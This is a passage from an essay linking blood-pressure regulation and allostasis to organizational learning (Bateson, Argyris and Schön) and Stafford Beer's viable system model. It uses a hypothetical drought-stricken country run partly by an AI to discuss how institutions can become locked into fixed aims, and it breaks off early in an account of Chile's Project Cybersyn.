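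It is unclear how much of long-term high blood pressure this explains. When researchers cut the baroreflex nerves in several species, pressure rose but returned to normal within days. The physiologist Arthur Guyton and his colleagues therefore argued that the kidneys set long-term pressure and that the reflex only smooths out brief changes. *Arterial Baroreceptor Reflex Counteracts Long-Term Blood Pressure Increase in the Rat Model* replies that this recovery does not rule out a lasting role for the reflex, since something else may compensate for its loss. That paper and the computer model both suggest that Guyton's conclusion was too strong, although neither implies that the kidneys are unimportant.

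When the set point for blood pressure resets during exercise, the reflex keeps its strength. The set point also resets in people with high blood pressure, but *Angiotensin II and the Cardiac Parasympathetic Nervous System in Hypertension* reports that their reflex is much weaker, and that a weak reflex predicts heart trouble and death. Their bodies therefore lose some of their ability to regulate pressure at any level.

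### Allostasis

In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed replacing homeostasis with allostasis, or "stability through change". *The Constrained Disorder Principle* (2025) recounts that they had noticed many diseases come from altered set points rather than from a simple failure to correct deviations. They argued that an organism stays stable by varying all its internal conditions to match the demands on it. For instance, raising blood pressure for a fight also means releasing more energy and suppressing parts of the immune system, so regulating each quantity separately makes little sense.

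By 2004 Sterling had made prediction central to the theory of allostasis. In his account, the brain uses what it already knows to estimate coming demand, then changes the body's set points in advance to meet it and keep the organism viable. Prediction helps because some responses are slow. For example, the circadian biologist Martin Moore-Ede had pointed out in 1986 that when a response requires new proteins, making them takes so long that an animal must start before the need arises. A government likewise has to build a reservoir before a drought.

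Many everyday changes fit this account. *Stratodynamics* (2026) notes that cortisol, a stress hormone, rises before waking, and that blood pressure varies with the time of day and rises before exertion. The taste of food prompts the pancreas to release insulin, which helps clear glucose from the blood. Swallowing water suppresses the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, even before the blood has been diluted.

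Recent experiments have looked for the mechanism behind predictive regulation. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* (2026) reports that swimming animals predict their oxygen use from how much they have recently swum, and that they cut back on swimming in advance when oxygen is scarce. The researchers traced this behavior to particular brain cells. They say that the mechanisms of most predictive regulation remain poorly understood, so the evidence does not yet fully support the general theory.

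Prediction can reduce the strain that stress puts on the body. *When prediction fails* (2026) describes an experiment in which European sea bass saw a signal one minute before a stressful event. These fish reacted less and released less cortisol than fish that got no warning. But an animal that constantly expects danger may keep its blood pressure and stress hormones high even when no danger comes.

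The neuroscientist Bruce McEwen studied the damage that accumulates when the body keeps making such adjustments for a long time, and called it allostatic load. Schulkin (2011), in *Anticipatory regulation of the internal milieu*, describes two forms of overload that McEwen and the biologist John Wingfield distinguished. In the first, an animal needs more energy than it can supply, as in a hard winter, and in the second, social conditions disturb how it regulates energy. *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation* (2026) notes that Sterling disliked the idea of load because he thought it too close to the old homeostatic view.

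For governments, McEwen's question seems at least as useful as Sterling's. The drought country could keep its constitution intact through ten years of changing rations and taxes but exhaust its farmers and officials in the process, and a measure of constitutional compliance would not show that damage.

### Whether homeostasis already covered this

Bechtel and Bich think Sterling and Eyer's criticism of homeostasis was misdirected. They argue that the rigid version, in which feedback returns a quantity to one set point, came from the cyberneticians of the 1940s and the textbooks that followed them. Cannon described ranges, and Bernard wrote of "relative constancy". Both cared about keeping an animal able to carry on its activities, so their theory allows a set point to change if the change serves that purpose.

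Cannon's experiments support this reading. When he excited cats for three to ten minutes, their blood sugar rose by 34 percent on average. The sympathetic nerves prepare the body for emergencies, and cats in which he had removed them showed no consistent rise. Cannon considered the rise in the first group normal, since a frightened animal may soon need the sugar as fuel.

Still, Bechtel and Bich concede that neither man discussed animals that maintain different conditions at different times. *Kinorhesis* (2025) calls both men's conceptions narrow by today's standards. *How should we teach homeostasis?* (2026) also identifies a simpler reason for the confusion, which is that Cannon sometimes used "homeostasis" for a stable state and sometimes for the mechanisms that produce it. The evidence for moving set points and prediction is good whichever word physiologists prefer. Allostasis mostly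 adds an emphasis on prediction, and it does not overturn the idea that the body regulates itself for some further end.

### Cannon's stable society

Cannon hoped that physiology could help governments. Early in *The Wisdom of the Body* he suggested that every complex organization, including social and industrial ones, may need "self-righting adjustments" to survive stress. In the book's epilogue, on biological and social homeostasis, he claimed that societies already have some crude stabilizing processes. For example, conservatism provokes revolt, which leads back to conservatism. "Hardly any strong tendency in a nation continues to the stage of disaster," he wrote, because opposing forces arise first. He published this claim in 1932, three years into the Great Depression, and the next decade contradicted it.

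In *The Problem of Regulation in the Organism and in Society*, a lecture that appeared in English in 2012, the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem called the epilogue the weakest part of the book. He pointed out that the swing between conservatives and reformers happens only in parliamentary systems, which people invented to channel discontent, and so is not a natural property of societies.

Canguilhem and some later historians also accused Cannon of believing that society regulates itself if left alone. Oberhauser and Arminjon reject that charge in their introduction to the 2024 French edition, *La sagesse du corps*. They argue that Cannon wanted to prevent the economic crises of his time and called for firm state regulation of the economy. They seem to be right, since Cannon called the existing processes crude and society "unstabilized". In a 1933 article, he asked whether the human body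 contains the secret of economic stabilization.

But this defense does not answer Canguilhem's main objection. He argued that doctors may disagree about what is wrong with a liver and how to treat it, but nobody disputes that a healthy liver is the aim. In a society, by contrast, people of good will can agree that child labor is an evil and still disagree bitterly about what should replace it, because they disagree about what a society is for. He concluded that a society has no purpose of its own and that its regulation, which people add from outside, is "always precarious".

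Canguilhem exaggerates the agreement in medicine. Doctors and patients do argue about aims, such as whether a risky operation is worth a few more months of life. But the patient can usually settle that argument. A state that tries to stabilize society in Cannon's way cannot settle its aims by asking one person, because its millions of citizens want different things.

### What the moving set points serve

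A body that raises its temperature during an infection has changed a set point, and biologists usually say the change serves survival and reproduction. That goal also explains why a rise of 2 degrees can help and a rise of 5 degrees cannot. Allostasis therefore moves the fixed goal to a higher level rather than removing it.

A government could work in the same way. Suppose the drought country guarantees each person 100 liters of water a day. In the worst year it lowers the guarantee to 60 liters to keep the hospitals open, then restores it to 100 when the rain returns. The set point has moved to protect public health, much as it does in a fever. A governing AI that could make such changes in advance would be far more flexible than a thermostat. But the country could still be locked in if the designers had made public health the AI's permanent goal.

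The comparison also fails for the highest goals. An animal's goals of survival and reproduction came from natural selection, and animals cannot collectively decide to change them. A government's highest goal did not come from natural selection, so people have to choose it. When an animal dies, others with somewhat different genes take its place, but a government without rivals can fail without a different one coming to power.

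High blood pressure shows what can go wrong even when the highest goal is sound. Most people with the condition feel nothing, and the nerve endings that sense their blood pressure have adapted to it. A doctor can detect it with an inflatable cuff, which does not adapt. Now suppose a government lowers its household water guarantee to 60 liters during a drought and keeps it there after the drought ends. Officials count a shortage only when a household gets less than 60 liters, so their reports show no shortages, just as they would during a successful emergency measure. A government that is allowed to move its own set points would need an independent check similar to the cuff, such as a record of what households received before the drought, kept by people whom the government cannot instruct.

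## Organizations that correct errors and organizations that revise their aims

A body adjusts its set points without deciding to, but the people in an organization can discuss its aims and change them. Since the 1970s, management researchers have asked how often organizations revise their aims and why they often don't. Some of their ideas come from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1904–1980), who studied how animals and people learn to learn.

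### Bateson's levels of learning

In 1942 a psychologist told Gregory Bateson that laboratory animals become "test-wise", meaning that after several experiments they learn a new task faster than animals new to experiments. *Gregory Bateson on Deutero-Learning and Double Bind* (Visser, 2003) recounts that Bateson called learning a task proto-learning, and the improvement from one task to the next deutero-learning, or learning how to learn. Suppose a rat needs 40 trials to learn its first maze, 25 for its second and 15 for its third. Its progress within each maze is proto-learning, and the fall from 40 trials to 15 is deutero-learning.

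By the 1960s Bateson had extended this into four levels.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-learning | Nothing, since the same signal always gets the same response | A simple electronic circuit |
| Learning I (proto-learning) | The response to a signal | An animal learns to press a lever for food |
| Learning II (deutero-learning) | How the learner divides experience into kinds of situation and recognizes each kind | An animal learns what experiments are like |
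| Learning III | The habits that Learning II produced | A religious conversion changes someone's character |

Bateson thought Learning III was difficult and rare because the habits of Learning II tend to confirm themselves. For example, a child who grows up able to see rewards coming but unable to influence them may become a fatalist who expects the whole world to work this way. A fatalist seldom tries to change anything, so seldom finds out that trying would have worked.

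### The porpoise experiment

In the 1960s, trainers at Sea Life Park in Hawaii wanted to show audiences how dolphin training begins. At each show they rewarded a dolphin named Malia for a behavior they had not rewarded before. After 14 shows in three days they had run out of behaviors to reward, and Malia began to invent her own, such as coasting across the tank on her back with her tail in the air. Bateson, who was working nearby, urged the head trainer, Karen Pryor, to repeat the procedure with another animal and keep proper records.

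Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly published the result in 1969 as "The Creative Porpoise" (an adviser to the park preferred to call all small dolphins porpoises). *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) summarizes it. The subject was Hou, a young female who had never been in an experiment. The team planned to reward a new type of movement in each session. The trainer blew a whistle the moment Hou made one, then gave her a fish. One observer watched from above the water and another through the glass wall of the tank, and they and the trainer recorded their comments on the same tape. The team later transcribed each session in 15-second intervals.

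For 15 sessions Hou mostly repeated what had earned fish before. When that failed, she fell into a fixed routine of leaping, turning over and swimming in a circle, which she once repeated 25 times in twelve and a half minutes. To keep her working, the trainers departed from their plan by teaching her some movements step by step, rewarding some old ones and occasionally giving her a fish for nothing.

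In session 16 Hou suddenly became very active. She did one mid-air flip 44 times, mixed with older movements and three others she had not shown before, including an upside-down tail slap. Visser writes that four of her movements that day were new to the species. Pryor and Chase write that Hou stayed within the normal range of her species and that only Malia went beyond it. Pryor ran the experiment, so her account is probably more reliable. At Bateson's suggestion, the trainers then added a rule that only one type of new response would earn fish. Hou learned this too, though with more signs of frustration and aggression. The experiment ended after 32 or 33 sessions, when her behavior had become too complex for the observers to describe reliably.

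Bateson concluded that the dolphins had learned something about their relationship with the trainer. Kuczaj and Eskelinen quote Pryor's version of the rule: "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable". Bateson also thought that the dolphins had escaped a potential double bind, his name for a relationship in which someone receives conflicting messages, suffers for obeying either, and can neither leave nor comment on the conflict.

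A study of two dolphins with an improvised procedure is weak evidence for a theory of learning. Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, questions whether the original report shows that the trainers were rewarding novelty itself. Some of what Hou did also has a simpler explanation, because animals generally vary their behavior more when old behavior stops earning rewards. The abrupt change in session 16 fits Bateson's reading better, but one such change in one animal is not enough to decide between the two explanations. Later trainers have taught many species to vary their behavior on request. *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* reports work with a larger group of animals under stricter rules, which prevented a dolphin from starting with an old movement and adding others to it.

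Even if Bateson was right, Hou only became far better at earning fish under a rule that people had set. She did not change what the whistle rewarded or who blew it. Deutero-learning can therefore leave a learner's aims unchanged. The drought country's officials might learn from each dry year how to write the next water law faster without making the country's constitution any easier to revise.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

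In 1974, the business theorist Chris Argyris and the philosopher Donald Schön distinguished between correcting actions and revising aims. Their *What Is an Organization That It May Learn* defines single-loop learning as learning that changes an organization's strategies, or the assumptions behind them, but not its values. For instance, marketing managers whose monthly sales fall short look for a new strategy to bring sales back to the target. In double-loop learning the values change too, so the managers might decide that the sales target was a mistake.

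Argyris and Schön took the distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning from Ashby, although the slow loop in his homeostat rewired the machine without changing its limits. They compare single-loop learning to a thermostat opening a valve, and double-loop learning to changing the thermostat's setting. But members of an organization have to question aims that they work under and may have built careers on.

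By this definition, the drought government's ten years of new water laws were all single-loop learning, because it depends on which part of the system changed, not how much.

The line between single-loop and double-loop learning is less clear in practice. Argyris and Schön concede that some of an organization's norms are local and others are fundamental to the whole. The officials who deliver the drought country's water guarantee see it as an aim, but a parliament concerned with public health may see it only as a means. The same amendment could then be double-loop learning for the water ministry and single-loop learning for the state.

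### A chemical firm that wanted growth

One of their cases is a chemical firm whose managers wanted sales and earnings to grow. They believed growth would come from technology developed inside the company, so they set up a research and development division. The division produced new technologies, as they had asked, but some were of little use to a company that made intermediate materials for other manufacturers. To profit from them, the firm would have to make and sell consumer products, which required unfamiliar marketing and had much shorter lives.

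The managers' first instinct would be to treat this as a performance problem and ask the division to do better. But if the division did better, it would produce more unfamiliar technologies and make the problem worse. The managers also wanted the company's affairs to be predictable. They may never have stated or questioned this aim, because while the firm grew by doing familiar things, they had not had to choose between predictability and growth.

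Argyris and Schön expect such a conflict between aims to appear as a conflict between people. Some managers champion research, and others defend the old business. If the chief executive belongs to one side and wins, or if the two sides fight to a draw, the managers have settled the dispute without learning anything. The managers might also find a kind of research that serves only the existing business and still delivers enough growth. That is a single-loop solution to what had looked like a double-loop problem, and it may be a good one.

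The managers revise their aims if they work out together how much growth they would give up for a given gain in predictability. They might then close the division and accept slower growth, or confine the disruption to one part of the company. If they cannot weigh the two aims against each other, they can ask why they hold them, including who needs operations to be predictable, which operations need to be, and what would happen if they pursued the growth target by any means.

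The case makes the distinction clear, but it doesn't show that firms that revise their aims do better. Argyris and Schön themselves say that the new values may be no improvement.

### Why people leave aims unquestioned

Argyris and Schön argue that people hold two theories about how to act. Their espoused theory consists of the rules they say they follow, and their theory-in-use consists of the rules an observer could infer from what they do. A manager may sincerely say she welcomes bad news and then cut off everyone who brings it.

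They found that almost everyone they studied acted on the same theory-in-use, which they called Model I. Someone following it tries to stay in control, to win and to avoid negative feelings, and keeps the reasoning behind decisions private. Most of these people espoused something closer to Model II, whose values are valid information, free and informed choice, and personal responsibility for the results.

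When many people in an organization follow Model I, they create defensive routines, which Argyris defined as any policies, practices or actions that spare people embarrassment or threat and also prevent learning (Caceres Auqui and Furlan, 2023, *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts*). Suppose an engineer knows that a product is failing. Her company tells staff to report problems early, but the last person who did so lost a promotion. She writes an optimistic report, her manager makes it more optimistic, and neither admits to doing so. She is in something like Bateson's double bind, since the messages conflict and she cannot safely point that out. New employees learn these habits from their colleagues, so the routine can outlast everyone who started it.

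To change such habits, Argyris and Schön first observed people at work and inferred their theory-in-use, then interviewed them to learn the theory they espoused. They showed participants the gap between the two and had them practice acting differently until the new behavior became routine. Programs like this can take 18 to 24 months.

### How good the evidence is

Caceres Auqui and Furlan reviewed 128 studies of double-loop learning published between 1974 and 2021, excluding Argyris and Schön's own, and found that researchers define the concept differently. Of the 24 studies mainly about the concept, 14 require a change in both thinking and behavior, as Argyris and Schön did, eight require only a change in thinking, and two require only a change in behavior.

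Measurement is a worse problem. Of the 45 studies that tried to detect double-loop learning, 24 used only surveys, and just five combined direct observation with surveys or interviews. If Argyris and Schön are right, surveys mostly record what people espouse, so more than half of these studies used a method that would fail. The theory is also hard to refute with interviews, because it predicts that people won't notice their own defensive routines, and a manager who denies having any fits that prediction.

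The interventions in the review seldom produced double-loop learning. In one, researchers adapted the Israeli Air Force's briefings and debriefings for hospital surgical teams. The teams learned to correct particular errors but seldom questioned the system that led to those errors, partly because the procedure did not routinely send their findings to hospital executives. An earlier review of hospital incident-reporting systems classed the findings of 33 of its 35 papers as single-loop. In a study of continuous improvement at work, employees showed double-loop behavior in 26 of 504 instances, or about 5 percent.

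These figures suggest that double-loop learning is rare, but they don't show that it is too rare. A nurse who fixes a faulty drip has no reason to reconsider what hospitals are for, and an organization that reviewed its aims after every mistake would get little done. The evidence more strongly supports the narrower claim that collecting error reports does not by itself lead anyone to revise an aim.

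Some of the more hopeful studies used computer models. In one, a company's staff compared their beliefs about future sales with a machine-learning model, tried out different scenarios and changed some of their assumptions. Such a model can give people a second opinion that isn't influenced by fear of losing a job. But the staff revised only their beliefs about how to forecast sales, not the aim of selling more.

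### Where revising aims could stop

People who revise an aim for a reason need a standard for judging the new aim better. If the chemical firm's managers choose growth over predictability because growth will help the firm survive, survival is their standard. Somebody can ask why the firm should survive, and the answer will need a standard too. The questions either go on forever or stop at a standard that nobody revises. If they stop, double-loop learning has only moved the fixed aim up a level, as fever does in the body.

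Management writers have proposed triple-loop learning, which they often describe as a change in an organization's underlying purposes or principles. But an organization also needs a standard for choosing between purposes, so adding another loop still leaves open which standard to use.

One reply is that an organization can test its aims against each other. The chemical firm's managers could use what they know about growth to question their need for predictability, and the reverse, without a third aim above both. Over many years they might replace every aim they started with, though never all at once. But a set of aims can be consistent and terrible. Argyris and Schön give the example of Adolf Eichmann's bureaucracy, which learned to send its victims to the gas chambers more efficiently. Checking its aims against each other might not have revealed anything wrong.

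Another reply is to hold a method fixed and let the aims vary. Argyris and Schön offer no final list of good aims. They say that people can judge new values only by examining the particular change and the inquiry that produced it. But their Model II is a standard for inquiry and has its own values. An organization could use open discussion to decide to end open discussion, but it would then have trouble discovering if that was a mistake. There is a good case for protecting the method more strongly than any aim it produces, much as Finnveden and colleagues suggest protecting a few endorsed sources of change.

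A fixed method still constrains the result, because somebody decides what counts as valid information and who may take part. For example, the people conducting a scheduled review of a central bank's inflation target may never ask whether inflation is the right thing to target.

The regress may matter less in practice than in theory. Argyris and Schön acknowledge that people can become trapped in the broad story lines through which they interpret events, which no evidence can refute. But they cite work by Schön and Martin Rein arguing that the parties to long-running policy disputes, such as those over welfare and homelessness, can sometimes examine their own story lines and reach a workable settlement. This requires enough agreement to make the next change, but not an ultimate standard.

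Open discussion can lead an organization's members to revise its aims only if some of them disagree with those aims. Argyris and Schön report the criticism that leaders use the ideal of the "learning organization" to win their subordinates' commitment, so that employees come to want what the company wants. Such employees could follow Model II and discuss the company's aims openly, yet still find nothing to revise.

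## Beer's viable system model of the firm and the state

Argyris and Schön studied how people in an organization reason about its aims. Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British management consultant and cybernetician, asked which jobs somebody has to do for an organization to survive, one of which is deciding what the organization is.

Beer called a system viable if it is "capable of independent existence", a definition he took from the dictionary. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) traces his interest in such systems to 1947, when he began a year running an experimental army unit of 180 illiterate soldiers. Visitors remarked that it seemed like a single organism. He later worked in the steel industry, and over 30 years he developed a model of five functions that he considered necessary and sufficient for viability in any organism or organization. The model's largest application was in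 Chile from 1971 to 1973.

### Five systems in a steel company

Beer used the example of a steelworks to explain the model in a taped seminar, also titled *The Viable System Model*, from Liverpool John Moores University's *Falcondale Collection*.

| System | Function | In a steel company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operations | The blast furnace, melting shop and rolling mill, each with its own manager |
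| 2 | Coordination | The production schedule |
| 3 | Control of the present | Senior managers who divide money and staff among the units, and auditors who check on them |
| 4 | Outlook on the future | Market research, product development and corporate planning |
| 5 | Identity | The board, or whoever else decides what the company is |

Beer justified each system by asking what would go wrong without it. The managers of the rolling mill and the melting shop both need freedom to run their units well, but they will clash. The mill manager wants 10 tonnes of steel an hour, all week. The melting shop manager has other customers and offers to send the whole order on Friday afternoon. If each keeps adjusting to the other's last move, the swings get bigger. System 2 damps them, much as a school timetable stops several classes from turning up at the same room. When Beer was a production controller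 at 23, veteran steelmen would not have taken orders from him, but they accepted a schedule because they saw it as a service.

Neither the unit managers nor the schedulers see the whole company, so the company also needs System 3. System 3's managers might close a profitable mill because the money would earn more elsewhere. They also commission audits (Beer called this function System 3*) so that they do not depend entirely on the units' reports.

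A company with only these three systems can still fail. Beer liked the example of a firm making whips for horse-drawn buggies that improved its machinery and leather, cut its costs, and could not understand why it was losing money while cars replaced buggies. Systems 1 to 3 deal with what he called the "inside and now", while System 4 deals with the "outside and then".

### The balance between present and future

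Money that a steel company spends on relining a furnace is not available for developing a new alloy. Beer therefore treated Systems 3 and 4 as a homeostat, in which each side's demands disturb the other until they reach a balance that both can live with. Two axioms from his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise* describe this balance in terms of variety, the number of distinguishable states a system can take. In symbols, with *V* for variety, they are

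*V*₃ = *V*₄
*V*₅ = the variety left over from the balance between Systems 3 and 4

According to the first equation, planners need to be able to match the range of proposals from the managers of present operations, or present concerns will dominate.

Suppose, as an invented example of the second equation, that the company has £100 million to spend. The operating managers ask for £80 million for repairs, and the planners ask for £50 million for a new plant. They settle on £60 million and £30 million but cannot agree on the last £10 million, so System 5 decides only that part. Accordingly, Beer described System 5 in the seminar as more concerned with monitoring the balance than with issuing orders.

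### Recursion, autonomy and alarms

In Beer's theory, every viable system contains smaller viable systems and forms part of a larger one, a property he called recursion. A steel company's rolling mill has its own schedule, budget and outlook on the future, and the company is itself one operating unit of the national economy. Even a weaving shed has a System 4, which Beer joked was the boss having a good idea in his monthly bath. But the future of the whole is more than the sum of its parts' futures. The Canadian manager of an international insurance company might consider opening an office in Saskatchewan, but only someone at the level of the whole company would consider one in Borneo.

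Recursion gives each unit a claim to autonomy. Beer held that the larger system should restrict a unit only as far as the identity of the whole requires. He compared this to breathing, which normally needs no attention but which a person overrides when running for a bus. The rule gives the manager of the rolling mill grounds to object when head office interferes, but whoever defines the company's identity also decides how much freedom its units have. Head office can justify standardizing almost everything if the company is defined as the cheapest steelmaker in Europe, but almost nothing if it is defined as a federation of craft workshops.

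Beer's model includes algedonic signals, alarms that bypass the hierarchy when news should not wait for each level of management to pass it on. He named them after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Beckford (1993), in a doctoral thesis on *The Viable System Model*, defines the algedonic mechanism as a device for transmitting such signals to senior management. For example, a crew that finds a crack in a furnace could have a direct line to the board in case its own manager is reluctant to stop production.

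Ordinary reports are easy to manipulate. Beer recalled hearing a company chairman ask his finance director what the balance sheet was going to show, and the director replied, "What do you want it to say, Chairman?" A board that relies on such figures cannot supervise anything, so alarms and audits provide a separate measurement, as an inflatable cuff does for a patient with high blood pressure.

### One shock, followed through the company

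Suppose the carmakers who buy half of the company's sheet steel start to use aluminum.

1. The rolling mill loses orders. Its manager cuts a shift and offers discounts, as existing policy allows.
2. The schedulers slow the melting shop so that unsold steel does not pile up between the units.
3. The managers in System 3 see that sheet steel is losing money while construction beams are not. Auditors find that the mill has been hiding unsold stock. The managers change the rule for dividing investment among the units, which is the first change of policy.
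4. The planners in System 4 report that the carmakers will not come back, and they propose buying an aluminum plant. The managers in System 3 object that the furnaces need the money.
5. The board makes sure that neither side simply overrules the other. If they settle on developing a lighter steel, the company has changed its policy again but is still a steelmaker. If they cannot settle, the board must decide whether the company makes steel or supplies carmakers with whatever metal they want. At this point its identity could change.

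The board considers the question of identity only because the planners and operating managers failed to resolve their dispute. If someone had invented a good enough light steel, the question might never have come up.

Suppose an AI takes over Systems 3 and 4 in the drought country and resolves nearly every conflict between this year's water supply and the next decade's. By Beer's axiom, System 5 would have very little left to decide, and the citizens would rarely have occasion to reconsider their constitution.

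### Whether System 5 can revise an identity

Beer's 1989 paper defines a viable system as one that can maintain its identity, but it also treats adaptation as a key part of viability. Beer admits that after enough adaptation an organization may not recognize itself, and he compares this to the old puzzle of whether an apple is still the same apple after a large bite. In the seminar he observed that a children's hospital can remain a children's hospital for centuries although all its elements change. For him, identity lies mainly in the relationships between the parts, so it can survive much change in staff and policy.

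Beer did not think that those at the top could simply look up the organization's identity. If a manager asks "What business are we in?", shareholders, employees, customers and tax officials will give different answers. Beer wrote that the worst confusion of his career concerned the purpose of a health system, which each interest involved defined differently. In 1972 he assumed that System 5 of the Chilean state was its president, Salvador Allende, but Allende told him that it was the people.

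Beer also saw that societies differ from bodies in what they pass on. An animal's offspring do not inherit what it learned, but each generation of a society inherits a mixture of tradition and recent novelty. He left open whether societies get this mixture right.

Beer allows identity to change but gives no procedure for changing it. System 4's job is to notice that cars are replacing buggies, but nobody has the job of noticing that the organization's identity is bad. If System 5 is the people, they can revise the constitution, but if it is an AI that enforces a fixed text, all five systems might work perfectly while the text never changes. Both states could be viable in Beer's sense, so we cannot use viability to determine whether a society is locked in.

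### Organizations that have stopped thinking

Beer described what happens when nobody exercises judgment at the top. Most directors have risen from System 3, and they are uncomfortable having no clear duties "beyond being wise and pleasant". When something goes wrong in operations, they take charge of a problem they understand and never return to their own role. If System 4 is also weak, System 5 collapses into System 3, and the organization keeps its aims because nobody is left to reconsider them. Beer compared the result to a decerebrate cat, whose higher brain has been disconnected. It kicks when prodded but cannot plan.

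In another failure, a part that exists to serve the whole starts to preserve itself. In *Syntegration*, another of the taped sessions, Beer gives the example of civil servants who secure their own pensions and knighthoods while ministers come and go. Their job is to help the minister, but they behave as if their department were an end in itself. An institution can persist in this way even if its founders never intended it and no AI enforces it.

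*The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), by the writer and former financial analyst Dan Davies, applies Beer's ideas to modern companies and governments. Davies describes "accountability sinks", arrangements in which a rule makes the decision and the people affected cannot reach anyone able to change it. In 1999, airline staff in Amsterdam shredded 440 live squirrels that had arrived without the right papers, because official instructions were to destroy them. In Beer's terms, the algedonic channel was missing. Davies also argues that the doctrine of maximizing shareholder value, together with heavy debts from buyouts, has pushed managers to focus on short-term cash at the expense of Systems 4 and 5. This plausibly explains why so many institutions seem unable to change course, but cost-cutting and fear of lawsuits would produce much of the same behavior, and Beer's model does not separate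 these causes.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics often say that the model treats an organization as a problem of information and has little to offer on power or conflict. Beer did notice conflict, and complained, for instance, that whips manipulate parliamentary business when they should only coordinate it. But he diagnosed this as people in System 2 doing the work of System 3, which does not explain why whips want to manipulate business or who could stop them.

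He replied more bluntly to critics who pointed out that people have free will. People accept constraints when they take on a role, he wrote, and those who find the system oppressive can leave if they are able to. Their leaving will make no difference to the system unless they are hard to replace. This may be an adequate answer for an employee with other offers, but it is a poor one for a citizen who cannot emigrate, and it would be worse still under a government with no rivals. Beckford, whose thesis is sympathetic to Beer, sets aside the debate about conflict as very theoretical. Beer later developed Team Syntegrity, which *The science of the unknowable* describes as a technique for discussion and planning. It could help people argue about aims, but the model did not originally include it.

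A second dispute concerns the comparison between brains and firms. Beer denied that it was an analogy and called it a homomorphism, a mapping that simplifies a system while preserving chosen relationships. In his notation,

*f*(*a*₁ + *a*₂) = *f*(*a*₁) + *f*(*a*₂)

If two shifts produce steel that sells at a fixed price per tonne, an accountant gets the same total revenue whether they add the tonnes first or the revenues first. But nobody can work out from that total which shift produced more.

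This makes the comparison more precise but doesn't show that it is a good one. Beer repeated Ashby's remark that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain for someone interested only in how it occupies space and time. A mapping is useful only if it preserves the relationships that matter, and Beer conceded that a modeler may have missed these without knowing it. Disagreement about aims, the basis of Canguilhem's objection to Cannon, may be one that Beer's model misses.

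The model is also hard to test. Beer accepted that nobody can prove a model and that it should be judged by whether evidence could refute it. He reported that he and others had found the five systems everywhere they looked, including in bakeries, railways, banks and honeybee colonies, although nobody had kept a systematic archive. But it is unclear what evidence would count against the model. If an organization survives without a System 4, Beer's answer is that it may not last much longer, which is hard to refute because he gives no date. His axioms equate quantities of variety, yet he told the seminar that users did not need to count them.

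Beer's best evidence was the speed of diagnosis. He wrote that a skilled user could find about half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so, including some the client had deliberately hidden, and he recalled that some managers suspected a spy. But an experienced consultant might do as well without the model. Beckford applied the model to a car dealership and other cases and reported failures as well as successes, but he was evaluating his own consulting work. O'Reilly's *The Viable Systems Model* notes that Beer called the model an insight machine rather than a technocratic solution. That is a reasonable defense of a consulting tool, but it does not support Beer's stronger claim to have found the necessary and sufficient conditions of viability.

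### Recent uses for AI

Since 2025, several writers have applied the model to AI, mostly by using its terms to describe AI systems or organizations that use them. Kellogg (2026), in *Viable Systems*, uses it to explain Strix, an autonomous agent he built before he learned about the model. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe commercial AI products in its terms and treat incident reports and kill switches as algedonic channels. *Serendipity with Generative AI* (2026) assigns generative AI a place in each of the five systems of an organization that wants to reuse its knowledge. Such descriptions cannot show that the model's five functions are the right ones, but they can reveal a missing function. A company might find, for example, that its AI agents have a schedule and a budget but no way to raise an alarm.

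Other authors use the model to guide a design. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025) proposes developing AI agents in a factory-building video game, and cites Beer to support the idea that efficiency and flexibility tend to conflict. The Viable System Generator goes further by using the five systems as the architecture of an AI agent that runs on a schedule and saves its state between sessions. Its maker presents it as an experiment on whether the model can serve as an agent's architecture. A working agent would show that it can, but would not show that an agent with four systems, or with none, would do worse.

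The most substantial experiment in this group tested the use of ChatGPT to score research papers. British universities spend heavily on deciding which papers to submit to a national assessment of research. In *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education*, Fletcher, Khan and Fletcher (2025) had ChatGPT score 822 papers from 11 institutions five times each, then worked backward from the published results to find which scores separated one grade from the next. They used Beer's model to interpret the AI as a substitute for a function that staff now perform, but the accuracy of the scores is not evidence for or against the model.

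In 2025 Beer's followers were still choosing their research questions on AI, according to Metaphorum's *Bridging VSM and AI* (2025), the program of a conference session. One topic was AI as a collaborator in System 4, the planning function. AI agents could also make it practical to test Beer's model properly, which it never was with steel companies. Researchers could give identical agents a simulated business to run, remove System 4 from half of them, and then change the market. If Beer was right, the agents without System 4 should do as well as the others until the change and fail more often after it.

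## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971–1973

Stafford Beer got to try his model on a national economy because a Chilean student had once worked for his consulting firm, SIGMA. The director of Chile's steel industry hired SIGMA in 1962, and Beer sent a team, which hired students as its work grew. One of them was Fernando Flores, who read Beer's books and later taught engineering. By 1971 Flores was 28 and a senior manager at CORFO, the state development agency, which was taking over private companies for the new socialist government of Salvador Allende. The historian Eden Medina tells the story in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) and *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012), for which she interviewed Beer and many of his colleagues.

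CORFO badly needed help managing state-run industry. Medina reports that by the end of 1971, the government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. It ran them through appointed managers called interventors and divided these jobs equally among the parties in its coalition, regardless of the talent each party had. Some interventors were unqualified or corrupt, and workers in some plants refused to listen to a manager from a rival party.

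Flores wrote to Beer for advice in July 1971. They met in London, and Beer arrived in Santiago in November. Beer explained the viable system model to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and easily followed the comparison with the nervous system. Allende wanted a system that was "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic", but he had also said he favored a centralized economy in which companies would have to conform to the government's planning. Project Cybersyn, whose name combines "cybernetics" and "synergy", was supposed to satisfy both wishes.

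### The four parts

The first part, Cybernet, was a network of telex machines, which print messages typed on distant machines. In *Project Cybersyn*, an excerpt adapted from her book, Medina writes that the national telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought but never installed. The team could therefore start connecting factories without spending scarce foreign currency. It sometimes won over a reluctant factory manager by offering a free telex. Cybernet was the only part of Cybersyn that the government used regularly.

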